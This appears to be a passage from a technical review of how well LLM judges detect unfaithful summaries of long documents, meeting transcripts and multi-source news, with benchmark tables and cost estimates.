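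In a further test with fixed chunk sizes, GPT-4o seems to do better with small chunks. Averaged over the six larger datasets, it scores 59.6% with chunks of 1,024 tokens and 51.0% with chunks of 8,192. This result is hard to trust because a typical QMSum excerpt fits in one 8,192-token chunk, so GPT-4o should do as well on QMSum with that chunk size as with the whole source. It scores 50.0% instead of 64.3%, so something other than chunk size must have changed.

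### The order of the documents

Language models often use information from the beginning and end of a long input better than information from the middle. To test whether this affects judges, Wan and colleagues ranked the parts of each source by their similarity to the summary. They put the most similar parts first, in the middle or last, and gave GPT-4o the whole source again.

| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
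|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| arXiv | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| ChemSumm | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| PubMed | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

The largest change is 7.8 points on MultiNews, where the order of the articles is arbitrary and shouldn't matter. If the 90 summaries are evenly divided between faithful and unfaithful, that is a net change of only seven verdicts.

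Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy is 63.3% with the relevant parts first, 61.7% with them in the middle and 63.1% with them last. The dip in the middle is consistent with position bias, but it is small. Reordering changed accuracy by an average of 3 to 4 points from the original, about as much as rerunning the same input did on the datasets without parts. Separating an effect of order from variation between runs would require repeated runs of each order.

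Wan and colleagues advise judging each summary sentence against each document separately and taking the maximum score, which makes the order of the documents irrelevant. This is reasonable when each claim comes from one document, but risky when a summary compares or combines documents, because the judge will reject correct sentences whose evidence is spread across them. Judging documents separately also costs more, about $80 compared with $37 for whole sources. Both methods process the full source for every summary sentence, but separate judging repeats the instructions and produces a written reason for every document.

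A sensible compromise would be to have the judge check each summary sentence against each document separately, then show it the whole source only for sentences that no single document supports. This would recover many of the claims that combine information from several documents, but it would not correct a sentence that the judge had wrongly accepted based on one document.

### LongJudgeBench measures something else

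These results describe a model from 2024. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) tests newer judges on LongJudgeBench, a benchmark built from expert judgments of long texts. The judges rate or compare research reports, scientific surveys, fiction and medical reviews, or decide whether a long chain of reasoning ends in the right answer. The texts they judge average 9,250 tokens. The benchmark tests general quality rather than faithfulness, and none of its tasks involves checking whether a source supports a summary.

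The best set-up, Qwen3-Max with reference material such as an expert-written report, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt agreed with them only 46.1% of the time. These figures can't be used as estimates of accuracy in judging faithfulness, but some of the failures matter for anyone who uses a language model to judge long texts.

Language models used as judges can overrate long answers. Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to a 12,000-token answer that spent only a few sentences on the user's question, while the human score was 5.87. When a judge compares two texts, their order can also affect its choice. After Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the two candidates, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier choice for 78.7% of the fiction pairs, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6. A judge that checks one summary at a time avoids this order effect.

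Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. Longer texts were harder to judge in some tasks, such as scientific surveys, but not in fiction. Some prompts exceeded the judge's input limit once they contained the text, a reference and a rubric. The benchmark counts these failures as wrong answers.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, investigated how judges reach a rating internally. They used two small judges, Themis and Prometheus, and news summaries into which GPT-4o had inserted errors such as a wrong name or number. They ran each judge on the corrupted summary, replaced some of its internal activations with those from the clean summary, and measured how far the rating recovered:

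effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

An effect of 1 means the replacement fully restores the clean rating, and 0 means it changes nothing. The lower half of the network, up to about layer 15 of 32, detected the error and passed the information to the end of the prompt. The upper layers turned that information into a rating, which settled at layer 25 or 26. Swapped names and negations led to harsher ratings than tense errors.

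This is evidence that the judges respond to the error itself and don't just rate the summary's style. However, Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the rating changed, so the study doesn't show how often a judge misses an error. The articles were also short, so it is an open question whether the same mechanism can find the relevant sentence in a 20,000-token report.

### Recent judges on long sources

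In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of newer judges. In their grounding benchmark, models summarise, rewrite or answer questions about sources of up to 32,000 tokens. A response fails if any of its claims lacks support. To choose the judges, they compared several models' judgements with human ratings of 320 responses, using an older prompt and a slightly modified one.

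Their precision and recall figures imply that 252 of the responses were faithful and 68 were not. The counts in the table come from the same figures.

| Judge | Prompt | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses flagged (of 252) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | new | 46 | 69 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 33 | 42 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | new | 31 | 42 | 64.5 |
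| Gemini 2.0 Flash | old | 23 | 24 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | old | 19 | 18 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | old | 20 | 29 | 59.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 19 | 54 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | new | 7 | 13 | 52.6 |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4o. The new prompt raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy by almost 10 points because it caught more than twice as many unfaithful responses, though it also raised nearly four times as many false alarms. The same prompt lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's balanced accuracy by almost 10 points. Since a prompt's effect can differ this much between judges, the prompt needs to be validated again whenever the model behind a metric is replaced.

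Accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge that accepted every response would be right 79% of the time, while GPT-5 with the new prompt was right 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues instead used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful classes, and selected Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.3) and GPT-5 (65.2) as judges. They selected the judges on the same 320 responses used to calculate these scores, so the scores are probably a little too high.

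According to the human ratings, 46 of the 115 responses that GPT-5 flagged with the new prompt were unfaithful, so a team that reads every flagged summary would find a real problem in two out of five. The true share may be higher, because raters miss errors too. In older benchmarks, Zhang, Feng and Zhou confirmed many errors in summaries that people had labelled faithful.

They also found that Qwen3-32B, as a judge, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of individual sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. If mistakes were independent, a judge with a 12% error rate would judge every sentence correctly in only about a third of DiverSumm's summaries, which average 8.5 sentences.

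Models from late 2026 may well do better, as *DocScope* suggests, but its results did not involve summaries. A fair comparison would require testing the newest models on the long parts of LongFormFact or on Cheng and colleagues' 320 responses.

### How much of the source to show

Giving a judge model the right text matters more than using an expensive one, according to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 human-labelled claims. All three models had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash.

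In a second experiment, on answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash only the three source sentences nearest to each claim. The judge saw 11% of the source, but the share of errors it found fell only from 92.7% to 90.8%. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to fail the standard the researchers had set in advance. Hiding the true source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

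These answers come from RAGTruth, whose longest source has only 2,632 tokens. The result is encouraging for evidence search, but finding three useful sentences in a few pages is much easier than finding them in a book. Evidence for a summary sentence is also more scattered than evidence for a short answer.

The source helped much less on the summaries in HaluEval, where it raised balanced accuracy from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues think the sources were too long for the judge to use. But these sources are ordinary news articles, so the wrong labels that Zhang, Feng and Zhou found in HaluEval may be a better explanation.

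Cutting off a long source can make a checker miss most hallucinations. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small checker that reads up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with one that reads 8,000. On 337 responses with sources averaging 17,500 tokens, the 32,000-token checker found 55% of hallucinations and the 8,000-token checker found 6%. The hallucinations were inserted by a language model and labeled automatically.

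Missing evidence may not explain the whole gap, because a checker that can't see the support for a claim might be expected to flag too many claims rather than too few. Liu and colleagues also argue that checking chunks fails when evidence spans several sections. This is plausible, but they tested only truncation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the long checker beats a short one that reads every chunk.

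### Prompts that help

Asking the judge for evidence is a simple way to improve it. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite them for every error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by half a point. The sentence numbers also make the verdict easier for a person to check.

Adding a human-written reference summary is riskier. On short news articles, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a reference summary. This is probably because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge then treats those facts as unsupported. A faithfulness prompt should therefore include the source but not the reference.

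The *FineSurE* prompt normally gives the judge the whole summary and a list of error types. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) found that sending one sentence at a time worked better for its method. Sending sentences separately also makes it harder for the judge to skip one, but a sentence that begins with "She" or "This policy" may be unclear without its neighbours.

A judge's scores also depend on how its prompt defines faithfulness. The judge prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) allows widely known facts from outside the source if credible references support them, so its scores are not comparable with those of a judge that allows only facts supported by the source.

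### Repeated runs and cost

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same summary from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the short news summaries of the SummaC benchmark. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. If a judge uses both labels equally often, an alpha of 0.33 means two runs disagree on about a third of the summaries, and 0.79 means they disagree on about a tenth.

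| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Taking the majority verdict across repeated runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off random sampling makes a judge more repeatable, but it doesn't make the judge's answer more likely to be right, and it slightly lowered accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test long sources, but GPT-4o gave different results for identical inputs on LongFormFact, which suggests that a single run isn't enough for long sources either.

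Running the judge three times triples the cost. For long sources, the cost depends mostly on how many times the judge processes the source. Checking each sentence of a fifteen-sentence summary separately against a full 20,000-token report uses 300,000 input tokens. At the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give, this costs $0.09 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $1.50 with Claude Opus 4.8, excluding output and any discount for repeated input. Checking the whole summary in one call costs about $0.006 and $0.10, respectively.

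A search step reduces the computation needed to check a summary sentence by sentence. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that splits documents into chunks of 15 sentences and retrieves up to five chunks for each claim. An NLI model accepts the claim if its entailment score is above 0.99, and a language model judges only the rest. Automatic acceptance is the weak point, because the inaccurate near-copies that NLI models wrongly score as entailed might never reach the judge. Sending the judge a random sample of the accepted claims would show how often this happens.

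## Summaries of meetings and other conversations

Most sentences in a news article or report make sense alone, but in a meeting people ask questions, answer in fragments and change their minds. A summariser has to turn this into plain statements, and a checker must then decide whether those statements follow from the conversation, even if nobody said them outright.

### Why support is harder to judge

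Suppose three colleagues discuss a product launch. Ana asks, "Could we move the launch to May?" and Ben replies, "Fine with me, I've finished the tests." Carla asks, "Has the supplier confirmed?" and Ben says, "Not yet." Twenty minutes later Ana says, "Then forget May, let's keep June," and Carla adds, "They'll raise their prices anyway."

Few of these lines can support a summary statement on their own. "Not yet" supports the statement that the supplier has not confirmed only when it follows Carla's question. "They" refers to a supplier last mentioned twenty minutes earlier. The price rise is Carla's prediction, so a summary saying "The supplier will raise its prices" presents her opinion as fact. Changing first person to third causes a similar problem. "I've finished the tests" can become "Ben said he had finished the tests" or "Ben has finished the tests", but the transcript shows only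 that Ben said so.

The summary sentence "Ben asked to move the launch to May" shares seven of its eight words with the transcript (counting the speakers' names), but Ana was the one who asked. A search that retrieves her question without her name omits the only evidence of the mistake. "The launch will move to May" shares five of its six words with the transcript but reports a proposal as a decision.

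Taking the highest score across pieces of the source, which works well for a set of news articles, also fails on the second error. The piece with Ana's question and Ben's "Fine with me" gives the sentence some support, and taking the highest score ignores the later piece in which Ana drops the idea. Later turns in a conversation can cancel earlier ones, so a checker needs to look for contradicting turns as well as supporting ones. SentLI retrieves both, which should help here.

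In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 750 human judgments on summaries of 150 short chats. Depending on the system, 36% to 50% of the machine-written summaries contained a faithfulness error, as did 17% of the summaries written by people. The most common error was a wrong subject or object. In one chat, a grandmother called Winnie tells a child that "Nanna has broken her leg", meaning herself, but one system wrote that Winnie's Nanna had broken her leg.

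### TofuEval

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers on dialogue summaries written by large language models. The dialogues were 50 interviews from MediaSum, a collection of NPR and CNN transcripts, and 50 city council discussions from MeetingBank, all between 800 and 1,200 words long. A language model proposed three topics for each dialogue. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller open models to summarise each topic in fewer than 50 words. Removing outputs that were not really summaries left 1,479 summaries with 3,966 sentences.

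Professional linguists judged every sentence and explained each error in writing. They also classed about 75% of the topics as main, meaning central to the dialogue, and the rest as marginal, meaning they come up only briefly. Unfaithful sentences made up 14% to 18% of the summaries on main topics and 28% of those on marginal topics.

The team sorted the errors into seven types: extrinsic information, misreferencing (a property or event attached to the wrong person or thing), opinion stated as fact, faulty reasoning, wrong tense or modality, contradiction, and subtle shifts of meaning. In one interview, a travel expert says he thinks the airlines have forfeited their right to operate without government intervention, and a summary presents this as fact. Another summary gives the total of planned cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs as 300,000.

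Two annotators labelled part of the data independently, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 for MediaSum and 0.34 for MeetingBank. The researchers then read the annotators' explanations and removed unjustified flags, such as complaints that a summary was incomplete. This review could not catch unfaithful sentences that an annotator had accepted, because accepted sentences had no explanations. Some unfaithful sentences are therefore probably still labelled as faithful, and the benchmark counts a correct flag on one of them as a false alarm.

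The table shows balanced accuracy for single sentences in the test set, which contains about 30 of the dialogues.

| Checker | MediaSum, main | MediaSum, marginal | MeetingBank, main | MeetingBank, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |
| AlignScore | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| SummaC, simple version | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| SummaC, trained version | 67.6 | 73.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
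| QAFactEval | 53.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| WizardLM-13B | 59.8 | 53.5 | 58.8 | 56.6 |

GPT-4 leads three of the four columns in this table and three of the four comparisons for whole summaries. Yet according to the paper's abstract, language models, including GPT-4, perform poorly as evaluators, and specialised metrics can beat them. The checkers make different kinds of mistakes, which explains the mismatch. On MediaSum's main topics, GPT-4 missed 69% of the unfaithful sentences but wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the faithful ones, while AlignScore missed 38% and wrongly flagged 24%.

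Of 1,000 sentences on these topics, about 175 would be unfaithful. AlignScore would flag about 306 sentences, about 109 of them correctly. GPT-4 would flag about 67, about 55 of them correctly. AlignScore is the better choice for someone who must find as many errors as possible and has time to check about three flagged sentences for each error found, while GPT-4 is better for someone who can check only a few sentences.

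Tang and colleagues also conclude that the specialised metrics detect every type of error better. That comparison uses recall alone, which favours a checker that flags a lot. The specialised metrics also had an advantage because the team set their thresholds on the development part of TofuEval, while GPT-4 received a prompt without examples. The abstract's claim that GPT-4 misses many errors is correct, but the results don't show that the specialised metrics are better overall.

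GPT-4 and all the specialised metrics have more trouble detecting errors on main topics than on marginal ones. When a dialogue contains little about a topic, summarisers tend to fill the gap from their own knowledge, and names or events that aren't in the dialogue are easy to spot. Errors on main topics more often rearrange material that is in the dialogue. GPT-4's results fit this explanation. In MediaSum, it missed 69% of errors on main topics and 34% on marginal ones; in MeetingBank, it missed about 62% and 13%. (The paper gives 46.1% for MeetingBank's main topics, but the balanced accuracy and false-alarm rate it reports imply 61.5%.) A stricter test would compare main and marginal topics within each error type.

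GPT-4's score of 90.3% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would check summaries by better models. The score comes from only about a dozen marginal topics, and it depends on summarisers that invent material. Even GPT-3.5-Turbo invented much less than the open models. If newer summarisers invent less still, the remaining errors will be more like those on main topics.

TofuEval also provides evidence for checking summaries one sentence at a time. On MeetingBank's main topics, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 56.6% when it judged whole summaries and 74.7% when the researchers combined its verdicts on single sentences. Adding the preceding summary sentences to the prompt made no difference in an initial test, so pronouns in the summary itself may matter less than one would expect.

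### What counts as an error

Three other datasets use different lists of error types. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) introduces DiaSumFact, which is based on short chats and excerpts of meetings. *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) introduces QMSum Mistake, a dataset of labelled summaries of full meetings. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) uses chats between a person and an AI assistant, so its results provide little direct evidence about meetings with many speakers.

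| Dataset | Summaries | Length of conversation | Error types | Includes omissions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval | 1,479 | 950 words on average | 7 | no | kappa 0.34 and 0.42 |
| DiaSumFact | 475 | short chats; excerpts of up to 700 tokens | 6 | no | kappa 0.39 to 0.59 |
| QMSum Mistake | 200 | 9,070 words on average | 9 | yes | alpha 0.78 |
| DIAL-SUMMER | 192 | 4 to 20 turns | 10 | yes | none in the main text |

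The kappas for DiaSumFact measure agreement within six pairs of annotators on whether a sentence had any error. When the annotators also had to name the type of error, agreement fell to between 0.25 and 0.44. They resolved almost all disagreements through discussion.

Applying the published definitions to the launch meeting shows how much the schemes differ, although some cells are debatable.

| Summary sentence | TofuEval | DiaSumFact | QMSum Mistake | DIAL-SUMMER |
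|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asked to move the launch to May. | misreferencing | entity | coreference | speaker misattribution |
| The launch will move to May. | tense or modality | predicate | hallucination | changed meaning |
| The supplier will raise its prices. | opinion as fact | other | hallucination | viewpoint distortion |
| Ana asked to move the launch to May. | no error | no error | omission | missed turn |

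The last sentence is faithful to what Ana said, but a reader who isn't told that she changed her mind will probably expect a launch in May. A meeting tool therefore needs to check for omissions separately from faithfulness.

A score that combines omissions and unsupported statements is hard to interpret. In DIAL-SUMMER, 73% of summaries have the error "missed conversation", which applies if a summary leaves out even one detail. Ramnath and colleagues call their own definition extremely harsh and exclude the error from their tests of judges. A judge prompt in *Faithfulness metric fusion* defines a faithful summary as one that conveys all important information, so a short summary with no false statements could fail.

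Whether "Ben has finished the tests" is an error depends on how the summary will be used. Ramnath and colleagues count it as viewpoint distortion, which affected 21% of their summaries, but they keep it separate from hallucination because it matters mostly when the stakes are high. In a summary of a call between a bank and a client, it could be important to distinguish what the client did from what the client claimed to have done.

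Error detection is weak on both DiaSumFact and DIAL-SUMMER. On DiaSumFact, checkers had to name the type of error in each sentence, and the best single method reached an average F1 of about 0.25 across the classes. QAFactEval scored 0.45 for wrong entities and 0 for wrong predicates, because it asks questions only about noun phrases. For example, it could ask who wanted to move the launch, but not whether the launch will move or only could. A classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on artificially corrupted sentences was 98% accurate on other such sentences but had an average F1 of 0.24 on real errors.

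The more recent DIAL-SUMMER has 192 summaries, all by Llama 3.3, with 835 sentences in total. The table gives balanced accuracy for deciding whether a summary has a particular type of error, with a separate prompt for each type.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 |
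| Wrong linking of details | 68.8 | 54.1 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 |

Both judges were close to chance on "changed meaning", which includes turning a question into a statement, as in "The launch will move to May". Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models accept small changes that the annotators did not. Without a figure for agreement between annotators, it is hard to know how well a second person would have done.

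They also report that judges detect hallucinations better when the prompt lists the DIAL-SUMMER error types. For whole summaries, GPT-5 rose from 66.1% to 67.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.4% to 68.4%, while Llama 3.1 fell from 64.4% to 61.0%. Only about 57 summaries have no hallucination, so each score has a standard error of almost 4 points. The list may help, but these differences are too small to show it.

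### Whole meetings

At 180 words per minute, a TofuEval dialogue lasts about five minutes. It can contain ambiguous pronouns and lead to misattributed opinions, but it is too short to include a proposal that someone withdraws half an hour later. The QMSum excerpts in DiverSumm are also only a few minutes long. QMSum Mistake is a useful complement because its meetings average about 50 minutes and nine speakers. They include staged business meetings, academic meetings and parliamentary sessions.

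Kirstein and colleagues generated summaries with GPT-3.5, the small model Phi-3 mini and three older models for long inputs. Of the 200 summaries in the dataset, 169 contain errors and 31 are error-free controls. They then had GPT-4 Turbo label each summary for the presence of each of the nine error types and generate an explanation. The table gives plain accuracy in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the share of summaries with each error.

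| Error type | One prompt for all types | One prompt per type | More common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 72.0 | 95.5 | 51.5 |
| Coreference, including wrong speakers | 63.0 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Missing topics | 81.5 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Hallucination | 59.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |

Asking about one error type at a time helped a great deal, and splitting up any prompt that combines faithfulness with style and completeness would probably help too. But hallucination remained the hardest type to detect. The paper reports an average accuracy of about 89% (the nine values in its table average 87%), but errors such as repetition, which a judge can find without reading the transcript, raise that average considerably.

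GPT-4 Turbo also reported a hallucination in about 14 of the 31 error-free summaries, a figure calculated from its accuracies on the full dataset and on the 169 faulty summaries. A user who rejected every flagged summary would therefore lose almost half of the error-free ones.

The human labels also warrant some caution. For a revised version of the dataset, annotators spent an average of 37 minutes on each summary, about as long as it takes to read a 9,070-word transcript once at 240 words per minute (38 minutes). The annotators could have found contradictions that stand out, but they had little time to search the transcript again for each claim. Their agreement may be high partly because the older models' errors are obvious.

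*Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2025) used that revised version to test MESA, an evaluator that makes several calls to GPT-4o. For each error type, one call lists passages that might contain the error, a second identifies which are real errors and how severe they are, and a third gives a rating from 0 (no impact) to 5. Using three steps instead of one raised balanced accuracy from 71.0% to 77.6% for hallucination and from 85.3% to 89.0% for coreference. In a more expensive version, several copies of the model challenge each draft answer and a moderator combines their responses.

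These results are in the same range as GPT-4's on whole TofuEval summaries (64% to 83%), so there is no sign that judges fail completely on full meetings. The comparison is rough because the summarisers and labels differ. A better test would give the same judge claims from full-meeting summaries, first with the relevant excerpt and then with the whole transcript, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the length.

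MESA's overall score is much less useful for faithfulness than its separate verdicts. It first computes a weighted average of the ratings:

impact = Σ(s · c · i) / Σ(c · i)

Here s is the rating for an error type, c is the model's confidence and i is a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The quality score is then 1 + 9 · (5 − impact) / 5, which runs from 1 to 10. A summary with the worst possible rating for hallucination and perfect ratings for the other seven types, all with equal confidence, has an impact of 5.5 / 8 = 0.69 and a quality score of 8.8.

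In the paper's tests, the correlation between MESA's scores and the presence of hallucinations was −0.33 at best, compared with −0.26 for a version of G-Eval. The correlation should be negative because errors should lower the score. MESA's best result used feedback from human labels on the same dataset, and the paper describes no held-out portion, so part of the gain may not carry over to new meetings.

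Later work has used MESA to compare summarisers. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) presents a system that extracts facts from a meeting and verifies them before writing the summary. Based on MESA scores, the paper concludes that this verification brings limited benefit with a GPT model. That may be true, but an evaluator that misses many hallucinations would lead to the same conclusion.

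*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) cuts off long transcripts, and its guidelines tell annotators to mark any fact from after the cut as unsupported. Groups often settle their decisions and tasks at the end of a meeting, so a summary could lose points for reporting them correctly. A metric that uses the full transcript would also seem to disagree with the annotators when it correctly marks these facts as supported.

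The other problem arises when evaluators check a summary against a reference instead of the transcript. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how Cisco evaluates summaries for its Webex products. Language models first turn the transcript into a structured list of topics, points and decisions, and judges then compare the claims in a summary with that list. On 114 meetings, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average accuracy, at 0.583, but the differences between the three models tested were not statistically significant. The list can leave out things that people really said, so an accuracy of 0.583 does not mean that 42% of the claims are hallucinated.

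### When the transcript is wrong

All these tests treat the transcript as the source, but a meeting tool usually starts from audio. If speech recognition attributes Ben's words to Ana, the summary "Ana has finished the tests" is faithful to the transcript but false about the meeting. A metric that uses only the transcript will rate it as faithful. If a summariser uses other documents to correct a recognition error, the same metric may flag the correct word as unsupported.

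In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) measured how often names and details are wrong. They generated 2,126 artificial meetings with a language model and a speech synthesiser, so they know who said what. The meetings average 16 minutes and about 2,900 words. To check realism, they showed people pairs of real and artificial transcript excerpts. People picked out the artificial one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

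They tested one set of OpenAI models and one of Gemini models on 238 of these meetings, first with the audio alone and then also with earlier meetings, emails, slides, name lists and voice samples. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, full context | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, full context |
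|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 16.2% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Tasks assigned to the right person | 48.5% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% |
| Same name for a speaker across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |

(The task figures for the two systems aren't comparable, because OpenAI's gives credit for partly correct names and Gemini's doesn't.)

Even at the lowest word error rate, the transcript of an average meeting contains about 275 errors. Most may be harmless, but the OpenAI system turned the payment standard "pacs.008" into "PAX eight", and a participant called Devon Ashby into "Bevan". Extra context hardly changed Gemini's word error rate but raised the share of tasks it assigned correctly from 7% to 63%. A summary can therefore name the wrong people even when the word error rate is low.

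An LLM judge did not reliably detect this improvement. On an earlier subset of 50 meetings, Gemini's faithfulness rating fell slightly with full context, although every measure based on the known facts improved. The judge compared each summary with a reference summary, which may have caused false alarms, as it did on news articles. A tool that assigns tasks should have a separate test of whether it names the right person.

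Artificial speech is cleaner than speech recorded in a real meeting room, so these error rates may be too low. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that in difficult recordings, the error rate for identifying who spoke when can vary by more than 10% between microphones. Zhong and colleagues found that 254 of 2,178 transcripts (12%) in a month of Webex data had both low overall quality and a lot of noise.

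It therefore makes sense to check summaries against both the automatic transcript and the audio. Comparing them with the automatic transcript isolates the summariser's own mistakes and takes little enough effort to do for every meeting. Comparing a small sample with the audio, or with a manually corrected transcript, shows how many errors reach the user. Listening may also help the people who write reference summaries. According to *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of the field, one study found that annotators wrote more factually consistent summaries from the recording than from a transcript.

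## Summaries of several source documents

When a summary has several source documents, they can contradict each other, which makes it less clear what counts as support. Suppose one news article reports that a factory fire killed 10 people and two others report 12. A summariser could write "12 people died", "Most reports say 12 people died" or "Reports differ on how many people died". Which of these count as faithful depends on how support is defined.

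### Three rules of support

Under an any-source rule, a statement is faithful if at least one article supports it by itself. Under an all-sources rule, every article has to support it. Under a whole-set rule, the articles taken together have to support it, so that a careful reader of all of them would accept it as accurate.

| Statement | Any source | All sources | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people died. | yes | no | no |
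| Most reports say 12 people died. | no | no | yes |
| Reports differ on how many people died. | no | no | yes |

The any-source rule accepts "12 people died", but it also accepts "10 people died", so a summary containing both sentences would get a perfect score. The all-sources rule rejects both numbers, along with every detail that only one article mentions, which makes it far too strict for a set of ten articles. ("At least 10 people died" passes under all three rules.)

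Whether the full set of articles supports "12 people died" is debatable. Two of the three articles agree on that number, so a lenient reader would accept the sentence, but a strict reader would reject it because it presents a disputed number as settled. Annotators need to know which standard to use, or they will label the same sentence differently.

Many metrics check a summary sentence against each document separately and keep the highest score. The table shows the effect in the fire example, using invented scores and adding a statement that no document supports.

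| Statement | Article reporting 10 | First article reporting 12 | Second article reporting 12 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people died. | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Most reports say 12 people died. | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reports differ on how many people died. | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The mayor resigned. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Using the highest score means accepting the statement that hides the disagreement and rejecting both statements that report it. A team that used this metric to choose a summariser would favour one that hides disagreements. Taking the mean or the minimum doesn't help either, because "Reports differ" gets almost the same three scores as the invented resignation. No way of combining the scores can reliably distinguish the two.

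One way to check a statement about the reports is to turn it into a question about the event. The checker answers "How many people died?" from each article separately and gets 10, 12 and 12. Counting the answers then confirms both "Most reports say 12" and "Reports differ". Another option is to show the judge the whole set of articles only when no single article supports a sentence. This could also let both statements pass, but the judge would never check "12 people died" against the whole set, because two articles support it.

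Sentences that connect facts from different sources need an extra check. One article might support "The factory failed an inspection in March" and another "The fire killed 12 people", but neither supports the claim that the failed inspection led to the deaths. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which evaluates summaries of long texts with tables, therefore prompts its judge to score the relation between linked facts separately from the facts.

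Some sources appear to disagree only because they were published at different times. Death tolls often rise, so if one article reports 10 deaths and the others, published a day later, report 12, then 12 is the newer figure. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) presents a dataset of search results that separates complementary information from conflicting opinions, partly based on whether one person could plausibly agree with all the views. The classification prompt in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) has a category for conflicts caused by outdated information. A checker can recognise such cases reliably only if its input includes the publication dates.

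When equally recent reports disagree, a summary should usually mention the disagreement. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of diverging historical accounts, gives the example of one source claiming 15,000 casualties and another claiming 1,500. A model that averages the two misrepresents both. In the fire example, the average is about 11, which appears in none of the articles.

Opinions are different because no later report can settle them. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify film reviews and found that critics directly disagreed on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40% of films. Their system converts each review into a list of positive and negative verdicts, then finds the combined list with the smallest total distance from the reviews. A language model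 only puts the result into words.

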